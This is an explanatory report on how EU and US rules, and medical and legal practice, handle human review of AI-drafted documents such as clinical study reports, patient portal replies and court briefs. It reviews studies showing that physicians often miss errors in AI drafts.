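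European regulators have considered a much stricter rule for drug manufacturing. Draft Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide, released for consultation in July 2025, would bar generative AI and large language models from critical uses. For less critical uses, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable, which the draft calls a human-in-the-loop.

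The ban may not last. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, some respondents to the consultation supported the use of generative AI, and the EMA is reassessing its position. It planned a workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that the annex is still a draft with no confirmed adoption date, and that the inspectors' work plan schedules a final text for the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that other requirements in the draft are also hard to meet with language models. For example, a company would have to prove that its test data were independent of the training data, but the buyer of a language model usually doesn't know what the vendor trained it on. Even if the ban is lifted, companies might therefore still be unable to use these models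 in critical manufacturing work.

### The EU AI Act and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it at work. The Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the current wording.

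Article 14 is mainly for the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
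- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These abilities combine parts of all three models from the 2019 guidelines. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

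Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the provider's instructions. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Otherwise, Osborne Clarke's text leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A hospital could appoint one trained supervisor or a whole team for a high-risk system, provided they can do the job.

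Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to most listed high-risk systems and covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. This comes close to human-in-command, because someone has to examine the planned use in advance.

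Many drafting tools fall outside these requirements because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside safety assessment. Some medical software qualifies. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and helping judges to interpret the law or apply it to the facts. The list does not include drafting lawyers' briefs, clinical study reports or brokers' advertisements.

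Even a system within a listed area may be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Simmons & Simmons' *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI over a medicine's life will not face the high-risk requirements. CIOMS still advises companies to assess each system individually, with legal advice where appropriate. A tool that suggests a diagnosis is more likely to count as a medical device than one that writes up a doctor's diagnosis, though the two may look alike on screen. In July 2026 the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

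The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the law's most consequential change. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

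The same law also relaxed a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that organisations must still promote knowledge of AI among their staff but no longer have to ensure a specific level of it. The CIOMS report was written before the change and describes the stricter duty.

### Published text under Article 50(4)

Article 50(4) of the AI Act is more relevant to everyday drafting because it applies to text from any AI system, whatever its risk class. It took effect on 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the AI's role. It doesn't have to if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The July 2026 amendments did not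 change this exception.

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) defines "published" text as text available to a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated readers. Private professional correspondence isn't covered, so an AI-drafted reply to one patient needs no label under this provision. A consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance isn't covered either, but investor reports on a listed company's website are. Advertising is generally not covered unless it makes claims on subjects such as health or consumer safety, so some public health advertising may need a label. A safety summary that a company sends only to a regulator probably doesn't count as published, though the guidelines don't discuss that case.

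The European Commission's definition of human review is unusually demanding. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy, running an automated review or approving the text after a cursory look is not enough. One of the Commission's examples of failure is an article that a second AI system edits and a human editor then checks only for grammar.

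The exception also no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off. For example, if a compliance officer reviews an AI-drafted sustainability report and the web team then asks an AI to shorten it, the company must label the shorter version or have someone review it again. Many organisations shorten or translate text after approval, so this rule could affect them more than the definition of review does.

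The guidelines do not require a signature or a particular review form, but they do call for the publisher to publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, which may be a company, a person or a job function. A publisher can show that it meets the review condition by following an approved EU code of practice. One that has not signed the code must explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the code's. A publisher that breaks the disclosure duty faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

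California has a comparable rule for medicine. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when a message about clinical matters was written by generative AI, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt. Both laws waive the warning when a professional has checked the text, so readers are better off without it only if that professional catches a good share of the errors. The European Commission's definition reduces the risk of a token review, but it describes what reviewers must do and sets no standard for how many errors they must find.

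### Signatures, checks and the decision to use AI

| Rule | Status | Signature or named approval | Checking the text | Deciding whether to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | In force | A lawyer signs each paper | Reasonable inquiry | Not covered |
| ABA Model Rules and Opinion 512 | Rules bind where states adopt them; opinion is advisory | None for AI output | Depends on the tool and task; full review for court papers | Managers set a policy; some uses need client consent |
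| FINRA Rule 2210 | In force | A principal approves most retail communications | No method set, but the text must be fair and not misleading | Not covered |
| ICH E3 | Guideline | An investigator or medical officer signs | Signer confirms having read the report | Not covered |
| CIOMS report | Expert guidance | Accountable people sign off the system | Depends on risk | Covered, including withdrawal |
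| EMA and FDA principles | Shared principles | None | Test people and AI together | Define the AI's role and scope |
| Draft Annex 22 | Draft | None for each AI output | Qualified staff ensure outputs are suitable in less critical uses | Would bar generative AI from critical uses |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | None for documents | Trained people must be able to oversee the system | Suspend use if it presents a risk |
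| AI Act, Article 50(4) | In force | None, but someone holds editorial responsibility | Substantive review, if the publisher wants to omit the label | Not covered |

Several of these rules can apply to one document. If a listed drug company uses AI to summarise a trial for investors on its website, Article 50(4) may apply to the web page, while the medical officer's signature covers only the study report behind it. The company can't assume that one approval meets both requirements, especially if the web version leaves out findings or changes their order.

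None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Rule 11 and Article 50(4) come closest to requiring effective checking, because both require a person to examine the substance. However, an authority would usually judge the reviewer's effort after something had gone wrong, and effort does not determine whether a reviewer catches a particular error.

The rules also tend to give the duty to sign and the power to choose the tool to different people. A junior lawyer may have to sign a brief that the firm's AI system drafted, and a medical officer may have to sign a report from a tool that another department bought. Both can refuse to sign a particular document, but for drafting tools outside the high-risk class, none of the binding rules in the table gives the signer a right to have the tool withdrawn. Opinion 512 and the CIOMS report assign that decision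 to managers, who will need signers to tell them about errors.

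## What does a reviewer have to do under each model?

Rules about signing seldom explain how to check a document, so each profession has its own routine. Medical writers had one long before AI. Haycock (2012), in *Quality control*, advised reviewers to gather the source documents, work through a checklist, and sign and date a record of the review. The reviewer would ideally be someone other than the author. Viswanathan (2026), in *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI*, lists four usual layers of review for regulatory documents: the author's own check, independent quality control, senior scientific review and final approval. Human-in-the-loop review of an AI draft keeps most of this routine. Human-in-command oversight adds decisions before the AI drafts anything and duties after the company submits the report.

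An invented trial makes the two models easier to compare. A company assigns 412 patients to a new drug or a placebo, 206 to each. Six people in each group never take a dose, leaving 200 per group for the safety analysis. An AI tool drafts the safety section of the clinical study report. According to the draft, 14 of 206 patients on the drug (6.8%) and 12 of 206 on placebo (5.8%) had serious adverse events, average liver-enzyme levels were similar in the two groups, and the drug was well tolerated.

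### Checking the draft against its sources

Under human-in-the-loop review, the medical writer can start with the numbers. Clinical Leader's *Quality Control In Medical Writing* (2023) calls this a 100% check, in which every figure must have a source that someone can retrieve. The writer opens the table of serious adverse events and confirms the 14 and the 12. The 206 comes from the table of patients assigned to each group, but the safety analysis covers the 200 who took a dose, so the correct percentages are 7.0% and 6.0%.

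The writer can spot this mismatch only if each table shows which patients it covers. ICH asks for this in its E3 guideline, *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1995). The writer must also correct the percentages wherever they recur. Haycock's checklist includes comparing the synopsis and conclusions with the main text, and ICON warns that small misunderstandings in data-heavy sections can grow into larger errors elsewhere in the report.

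To find omissions, the writer has to work from the sources to the draft. The ICH guideline has separate headings for laboratory values over time, changes in individual patients, and individual abnormalities that matter clinically. The draft covers only the averages. In the table of abnormal values, the writer finds that liver enzymes rose above three times the normal limit in five patients on the drug and none on placebo. Leaving this out is a material error because it could change a regulator's view of the drug. A reviewer who only traced the draft's sentences to their sources would have missed the error, since the sentence about average liver-enzyme levels was true.

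Real drafts show a similar pattern. In the Takeda test, Eser and colleagues found that every section scored above 89% for correctness, but the two toxicology summaries scored only 32% and 59% for completeness. A single assessor gave these scores. Still, a reviewer who checked only the text on the page would have concentrated on correctness, where the tool did best.

The writer then checks the interpretation. The writer can't confirm from a table that a drug was "well tolerated", so they ask the study physician, who replaces the phrase with a plain account of the liver findings. The writer separately checks the wording against the company's template. For example, "adverse reaction", unlike "adverse event", implies that someone suspects the drug of causing the problem. After making the corrections, the writer completes the checklist and passes the report on for the remaining reviews and the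 medical officer's signature.

Published accounts of current practice describe roughly this arrangement. Craven (2025) reports in *Convergence* that Biogen uses generative AI to help draft study reports and that its medical writers keep ownership of those reports. A speaker from the software company TrialAssure said at the same conference that there was no standard approach yet.

### The verification bottleneck

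Joshua Kim spoke about checking AI drafts at the 2026 Pacific Coast Conference of the American Medical Writers Association (AMWA). According to AMWA Northern California's summary, *The Verification Bottleneck*, he argued that companies lose most of AI's efficiency gains in the review after drafting. Writing a study report is slow, but the writer gets to know the trial in the process, including which endpoints mattered and why certain numbers look odd. Someone who receives a long AI draft has to gain that knowledge before they can judge the text.

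In the invented trial, a writer working without AI would have had to choose between 206 and 200, and would probably have seen the liver results while deciding what to include. The reviewer of the AI draft sees a finished sentence, with no sign that there was a choice to make.

Kim also noted that human writers tend to hedge when they are unsure, and reviewers have learned to look more closely at those passages. Language models often write just as confidently when they are wrong, so reviewers have fewer clues about where to look.

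Part of this problem is older than AI, because Haycock's independent reviewers also checked text they had not written. But they could ask the author about a strange figure. With an AI draft, perhaps nobody on the team has worked through the tables. Kim recommends giving drafting and verification to different people, so that the reviewer comes to the draft fresh. This does less to replace the knowledge a human author would have had, unless the person running the tool has also studied the data.

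Many drafting tools link each statement to its source, which saves the reviewer some searching. In Pickett and de Langsdorff (2025), two employees of the software company Yseop describe functions that show the reviewer the source table and any edits to the AI's text. Kim considers such links useful but not enough, because someone still has to decide whether the tool used the right source and drew the right conclusion. In the example, a link from the 206 would lead to a real table containing that number. Links also can't show the reviewer a finding that the draft left out.

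Long drafts add to the reviewer's work. The AI drafts in the Takeda test were three to five times as long as documents by expert writers. Eser and colleagues estimated that 70–80% of cases needed cutting and 60–70% needed reorganising. A reviewer has to read a repetitive passage before deciding to delete it, and must check that each repetition gives the same figure.

Kim argues from professional experience and gives no measurements, but some figures from the drug company Merck are consistent with Kim's account. Merck (2025) reported that its platform can produce a first draft of a study report in as little as five minutes, and that a first draft fully reviewed by people takes 80 hours on average, down from 180. If both figures describe the same process, people's work takes up nearly all of the 80 hours. Merck did not say how much of that time was spent on checking.

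### Claims about time saved

Companies' estimates of the time saved differ partly because the companies measure different things. Merck's figure includes human review of the first draft, so it is more informative than one that leaves review out. Merck also reported half as many errors in its drafts, but didn't say how many reports it compared or who counted the errors. The consultancy McKinsey gives the same figures, but it helped build the platform, so its account is not independent confirmation.

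ICON estimates from internal experience that AI cuts drafting time by about 30%, and an article in the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development gives the same figure as typical for study reports. Claims for narrower tasks are larger. In the same article, Yseop's Timothy Martin says software can write a patient narrative, a short account of what happened to one person in the trial, in seconds instead of four or five hours. That comparison leaves out the time someone needs to check the narrative against the patient's records.

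Weave, whose tool Takeda tested, makes the largest claims. The 97% time saving in Takeda's test covers only first drafts and is based on an estimate of how long manual drafting takes. In pharmaphorum's *Balancing efficiency with risks*, Weave's chief product officer claims a 70–80% reduction in drafting time for standard documents and 96% factual accuracy across 100 studies. If that means 96% of statements were correct, a report with 1,000 factual statements would contain 40 errors for the reviewer to find.

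Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a supplier's customer story, claims that the drug company has halved its review cycles. Fewer cycles might mean better drafts or less thorough reviews. ICON says that its writers use the time they save to examine documents more closely, while Kim believes that review takes up much of the time saved. Companies would need to publish review hours separately, along with the errors that remained after review, to show which is more common.

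### Decisions before drafting

Under human-in-command oversight, managers would first decide which sections of the report the AI may draft. Kim suggests sorting them by risk. The ethics section of a study report mostly follows a template and requires little judgment, whereas the clinical overview in a drug application requires careful reasoning about what the data mean. In the invented company, managers let the AI draft the ethics, study design and laboratory sections, while people write the sections on deaths and the overall safety conclusions.

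The law firm Hogan Lovells also advises companies to define narrow uses for AI instead of adopting one broad rule. Its *Practical considerations for using AI in analyzing clinical data* treats interpreting patient data as higher risk and drafting help as lower risk, if qualified people review the result and take ownership of it. One lower-risk example is an executive summary of a study report that people prepared by traditional methods. An AI-drafted laboratory section is harder to classify, because a tool that chooses which liver results to mention is already interpreting the data to some extent.

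Managers can record such decisions the same way as a review. *Checklist for use of AI in the generation of a manuscript*, from ISMPP, a society for medical publication professionals, is for journal articles based on study reports and has spaces for initials and dates beside each step. Under the checklist, someone must confirm that the AI model suits the task and get the project owner's approval before using it. A company could add similar lines to its study report checklist.

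The second decision is which sources the tool may use. In the workflow that Pickett and de Langsdorff describe, writers connect the protocol and trial tables to the draft before the trial data are final, sometimes using test runs of the tables. They review and lock the sections that don't depend on results, then generate the results sections once the final data arrive. The early start saves time, but a preliminary number could remain in the final report. The invented company therefore requires the tool to use only final tables for results, and the writer confirms the version of each table before drafting begins.

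Managers must also decide what error rate they can tolerate. Draft Annex 22 covers drug manufacturing, not study reports, but its approach is useful here. It would require an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company must know how well the old process performed. Few companies could easily meet that condition for study reports. Viswanathan, who works for the AI vendor Peer AI, points out that the field has no common measure of quality and that documents either pass or fail review. Managers would first have to recheck a set of older reports to learn how many errors people had left in them.

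Suppose the invented company does this and then runs the tool on ten past trials. The company allows up to two minor errors per 100 statements, but no omitted safety findings or wrong counts of serious events. If the tool leaves out a liver finding in one trial, managers can restrict it to the ethics and study design sections.

The AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing company Resaro examined a tool that Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, uses to draft study reports. Resaro counted invented details, misrepresented details and omissions of critical information as errors. It used a second AI model to compare the draft with its sources, then had people check the passages that the model flagged. Testing a single report required about three weeks of preparation, two to obtain approvals and one to prepare the data, and another week to run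 the test and review the results.

Resaro found the second model generally reliable, but the test had two important weaknesses. Resaro could not obtain the original protocol and tables, so it reconstructed them from the finished report. Any finding missing from the whole report would therefore have been missing from the test. Because people mainly checked flagged passages, Resaro also couldn't tell how many errors the second model had overlooked. The foundation published no error rate, so managers elsewhere could copy the method but would have no figure to compare with their own.

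### Monitoring and suspension after release

A human-in-the-loop reviewer's work on a report normally ends when the company submits it. Under human-in-command oversight, the writer also logs each correction with its type and severity, and someone compares the logs across reports. In the invented company, two more writers find percentages based on patients who never took a dose. Each corrects the numbers and assumes the error is isolated. The person comparing the three logs suspects a common cause, such as a wrong link in the template or a vendor's update to the model.

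That person reports the problem to the manager responsible for the tool, who suspends AI drafting of the laboratory section. Writers draft that section themselves while the company investigates. A reviewer also rechecks the reports already submitted, and the company sends corrections to the regulator if necessary. Managers let writers resume using the tool only after it passes the original test again.

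The company can detect such changes sooner if it knows about updates. Hogan Lovells recommends contracts that require vendors to give advance notice of changes that could affect performance. Draft Annex 22 would require manufacturers to document any change to a model and assess whether it needs retesting. If they have tested a model less because an operator checks its output, they would also have to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance. If the same rule were applied to study reports, the company would have to measure the reviewer's work as well as the tool's.

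Managers also need to choose their measurements carefully. Viswanathan recommends tracking post-edit distance, the proportion of an AI draft that people change before approval. In one of Viswanathan's examples, a draft gives the length of a 23-month drug stability study as 24 months. Correcting the error changes one of 117 characters, a post-edit distance of 0.85%. If the reviewer had missed it, the distance would have been zero, which is a better score. Viswanathan acknowledges that the measure does not distinguish factual corrections from stylistic ones, and combines it with other scores, including one for accuracy. Even so, a fall in edits could mean either that the tool has improved or that writers have become less careful.

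| | Human-in-the-loop review | What human-in-command oversight adds |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trace figures, look for omissions, check interpretation and wording, correct and approve | Decide where AI may draft, set error limits, test the tool and look for patterns across reports |
| Information | The draft, protocol, analysis plan, trial tables and template | Test results, correction logs, regulators' questions and notices of model changes |
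| Expertise | Medical writing and knowledge of the trial and disease | Testing, statistics and knowledge of how the tool fails |
| Time | Hours or days for each report | Often weeks before first use, then regular monitoring |
| Authority | Correct the report or refuse to approve it | Restrict, suspend or withdraw the tool for all reports |
| Record | Completed checklist, corrections, signature and date | Permitted uses, error limits, test results, incidents and suspensions |

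Different people can do the work in the two columns, although managers depend on reviewers to log errors accurately. Much of the right-hand column comes from recommendations and draft rules. Merck, ICON and Biogen have described how their medical writers oversee AI drafts, but without giving a tolerable error rate or a rule for suspending the tool.

### The same tasks for a court filing

A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted brief would follow similar steps. The lawyer looks up each case to confirm that it exists and that no later decision has overturned it, then reads the passage behind each quotation. A database search can settle whether a case exists, but the lawyer has to judge whether it supports the argument. The lawyer also checks factual claims against the evidence in the case and makes sure the brief meets the court's rules on form, then corrects the draft and signs it.

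Omissions are harder to find in a brief than in a study report. A trial produces a finite set of final tables, and a medical writer can compare each one with the draft. A missing precedent may not be in any source the AI used, so a lawyer has to do some independent research even if every citation in the draft is correct.

Under human-in-command oversight, the firm's managing lawyers would decide in advance what the tool may do. They might let it summarise the evidence but leave the search for precedents to people, or restrict it to a legal database the firm trusts. They could test it on old briefs whose citations are already verified. If a judge or opposing lawyer later found an invented case, the lawyer who signed the brief would have to deal with it. The managing lawyers would suspend the tool and have someone check every other brief it had helped to draft, including those already signed.

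## Do professionals catch errors in AI-drafted documents?

Professionals often miss errors in AI-drafted documents, although few studies have measured how often. In the most direct test, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Results for clinical notes are more mixed, and most of that research measured editing, time or quality instead of counting the errors reviewers caught and missed. There is even less evidence on lawyers and medical writers.

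### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

A patient portal is a website or app through which patients write to their doctors. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft replies to these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The clinician can edit the draft, send it unchanged or write a new reply.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each handled 18 patient messages in a simulation. Every message came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained an error. The researchers checked whether each physician removed the error before "sending" the reply (design summarised in PcMED Project,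 *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*).

One draft misspelt a medication name, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts failed to recognise an emergency. In one, the patient had signs of a possible blood clot. In the other, a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

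For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without correcting its error. On each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error but no more than nine sent the text unedited, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those reviews as successful.

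In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. These favorable ratings were therefore a poor indicator of how safely the physicians were using the tool.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the AI drafts caused the misses. Some physicians might have overlooked the signs of a blood clot while writing their own reply. The catch rate also depends on the four errors tested, and it counts a misspelt drug name the same as a child's medical emergency. The physicians also did not know the patients. A family doctor might remember that the child had diabetes, but might also read less carefully at the end of a long day than a volunteer in a study.

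### Patient messages in everyday use

Research on real portals is larger but provides less evidence about errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 American studies published between 2023 and 2025. Seven took place in live record systems and used GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The other 16 were simulations.

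The review sorts the outcomes that researchers measured into five groups: information quality, communication quality, users' opinions, use and efficiency, and mixed measures such as potential for harm. The 23 studies describe how good the drafts were and what clinicians thought of them, but none of the five groups includes the share of errors that reviewers caught or the number of faulty drafts that reached patients after review.

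In one of the simulations, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical messages posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. If a clinic received 1,000 such drafts and its staff caught a third of the dangerous ones, about 47 dangerous drafts would still be sent. This figure is only an illustration, because it combines two small studies of different doctors and different messages. It also assumes that clinicians use every draft, which they don't in practice.

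In the live pilots that reported usage, clinicians used no more than 20% of the drafts on average. Low use could protect patients if clinicians mainly reject drafts with errors, but they may also reject drafts that are too long or have the wrong tone. Hu and colleagues point out that few studies have looked at why clinicians who say they like the drafts seldom use them. Testing whether clinicians filter out errors this way would require comparing the errors in the drafts they used with those in the drafts they rejected.

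The evidence on time is also mixed. The review found no significant change in how long clinicians took to reply, and in one randomised pilot they spent longer reading, either because they were checking carefully or perhaps because the drafts were long. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in a later New York University study saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing the drafts might offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and likewise describes low adoption, inconsistent time savings and a near-universal need for clinicians to edit the drafts before sending them. This need makes it seem more worrying that some physicians in Biro's simulation sent faulty drafts unedited.

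*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026), a Dartmouth study, is much larger, but it inferred the amount of editing and did not measure time. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and the replies clinicians had written to them. They used most of these conversations to train AI models and evaluated the drafts on test sets totaling 700 messages.

For the test, AI models drafted replies, and a separate model compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. No clinician edited a draft, so the researchers inferred the edits from this comparison. They assumed that the clinician would have kept draft text that matched the clinician's reply, deleted the rest of the draft, and added any text that appeared only in the clinician's reply.

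The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced drafts that contained 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of the draft text matched the clinician's reply. The combined score was 26%, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the score was 24%, so by this measure a colleague's reply is about as poor a starting point as the AI's. Much of the predicted editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians and cannot be read as a count of AI errors.

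Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, goes further than the paper. It says that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own, but also that future work will study how long editing takes. It describes the portal as using AI to draft replies, whereas the paper says that the hospital network does not allow the models to be used for live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the paper, guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit once physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. That is a reasonable target for a trial, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

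### Visit notes and discharge notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use them, argues that the usual safeguard, the doctor's review of the draft, works only if the doctor is competent at reviewing and actually does it. According to the paper, there is no published evidence on either condition, because studies of these tools in use have concentrated on documentation time and the burden on clinicians.

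In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of them for errors. The error rates from this pilot, given earlier, include only errors the physicians noticed, so they can't show what share of errors physicians catch. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that physicians edited a median of 9% of a note's text. As the portal study showed, that figure doesn't indicate whether they edited the parts that needed correcting.

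The number of errors found also depends on how they are verified. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), that ran three commercial AI scribes through 142 recorded or simulated consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The companion study used AI models to verify suspected errors and then varied their instructions. With the same model and evidence, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79.0%, depending on the instructions.

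People and software can disagree just as widely. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many faulty notes, or the software may have flagged harmless differences in wording. If a hospital treats the clinicians' figure as the true error rate, it will tend to overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

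*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a Korean study, comes closer to measuring a catch rate because the researchers checked the drafts themselves. As described earlier, five of the six physicians removed the one invented entry, but six decisions about one error are far too few to support a general rate.

The design may also have made the error easier to spot. The physicians first wrote notes for all 50 cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. A physician who had already written up the patient without a splint was well placed to notice one in the draft. Familiarity with the cases may also explain part of the drop in median time per note, from 69.5 seconds to 32.

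Three other emergency physicians then rated the notes without knowing how they had been produced. For correctness, on a scale from 1 to 5, the unedited AI drafts scored 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the manual notes 4.20. Completeness followed the same order. Editing made the drafts more concise, but it seems to have made them slightly less correct and less complete. The difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only each rater's first 50 cases, and the raters agreed only weakly on correctness.

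Even so, the result suggests that reviewers can add errors as well as remove them, and a catch rate doesn't count the errors they add. If a draft is already good, the reviewer has little to fix, and a hurried cut may remove something the next doctor needs.

The most encouraging figures come from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both percentages are shares of notes, review removed these errors from about 88% of the affected notes. But speech recognition errors are mostly misrecognized words, which often look strange on the page, while a language model is more likely to produce a fluent sentence about something that never happened.

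The same review also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, about eight times as long as the Korean physicians took. This suggests that an organisation can't assume review will take only seconds. The notes were of different kinds, though, so the longer time doesn't prove that the check was better.

### Comparison with human-written drafts

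People also miss errors in text that other people wrote, so a low catch rate for AI drafts means little unless it is compared with the rate for human drafts. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They used "hospital courses", the sections of discharge summaries that recount what happened during a patient's stay.

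One study compared two versions of a document for each of 100 admissions at NYU's hospitals, one written by physicians there and one by an AI tool based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident doctors edited the documents. For each admission, a resident read the patient's record for 10 minutes and then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing who or what had written it. The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the human text.

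Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing their origin. They judged the edited AI versions more complete. On invented or wrong content, they saw no difference in 64.5% of comparisons, preferred the human version in 26% and preferred the AI version in 9.5%. Most preferences for the human version were slight. The physicians attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

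Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. A simpler explanation could be that the AI drafts contained more errors to begin with. If the AI drafts had ten invented details and the human drafts had five, residents who were equally careful with both and caught 60% would leave four in the AI versions and two in the human ones. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study can't show whether the residents reviewed the AI drafts less carefully or the drafts were worse. The tool also worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order, and newer models no longer need that workaround.

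The distinction is important to an organisation that wants to reduce errors in its final documents, because one explanation calls for better review and the other for a better tool. For patients, the total number of errors left in the final document matters more than the distinction.

Other evidence on human-written text comes from error-detection tests. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* tested AI models on reports from clinical practice. The best model detected 83% to 94% of errors, depending on the set of reports, and matched radiologists' performance. If radiologists did about that well, they far outperformed the physicians in the portal study. However, the radiologists were checking reports in their own specialty and would have known there were errors to find, while each physician in the portal study was mainly trying to answer 18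 patient messages.

Fox and colleagues also cite MEDEC, a benchmark of clinical texts, some of which contain a wrong statement. One physician judged correctly whether a text contained an error 81% of the time, and the other 69%. These accuracy figures include texts that the physicians correctly judged to be error-free, so they can't be compared directly with a catch rate of 33%.

Human-written notes are an imperfect standard too. When Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with consultation transcripts, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of between 7 and 11 per note, depending on the collection. More than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. No person confirmed these findings, so the true numbers may be lower. Many omissions may also have been sensible, since doctors don't write down everything a patient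 says.

None of these studies gave the same reviewers AI-written and human-written texts containing the same known errors, so the claim that AI drafts are harder to check than human ones is plausible but unproven.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

A wrong statement gives the reviewer something to question. In the study of 565 notes, two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. A doctor who had made the call and read the note attentively could see that this was impossible. If the scribe had instead left out an allergy the patient mentioned, the doctor would have had to remember the allergy to notice the omission.

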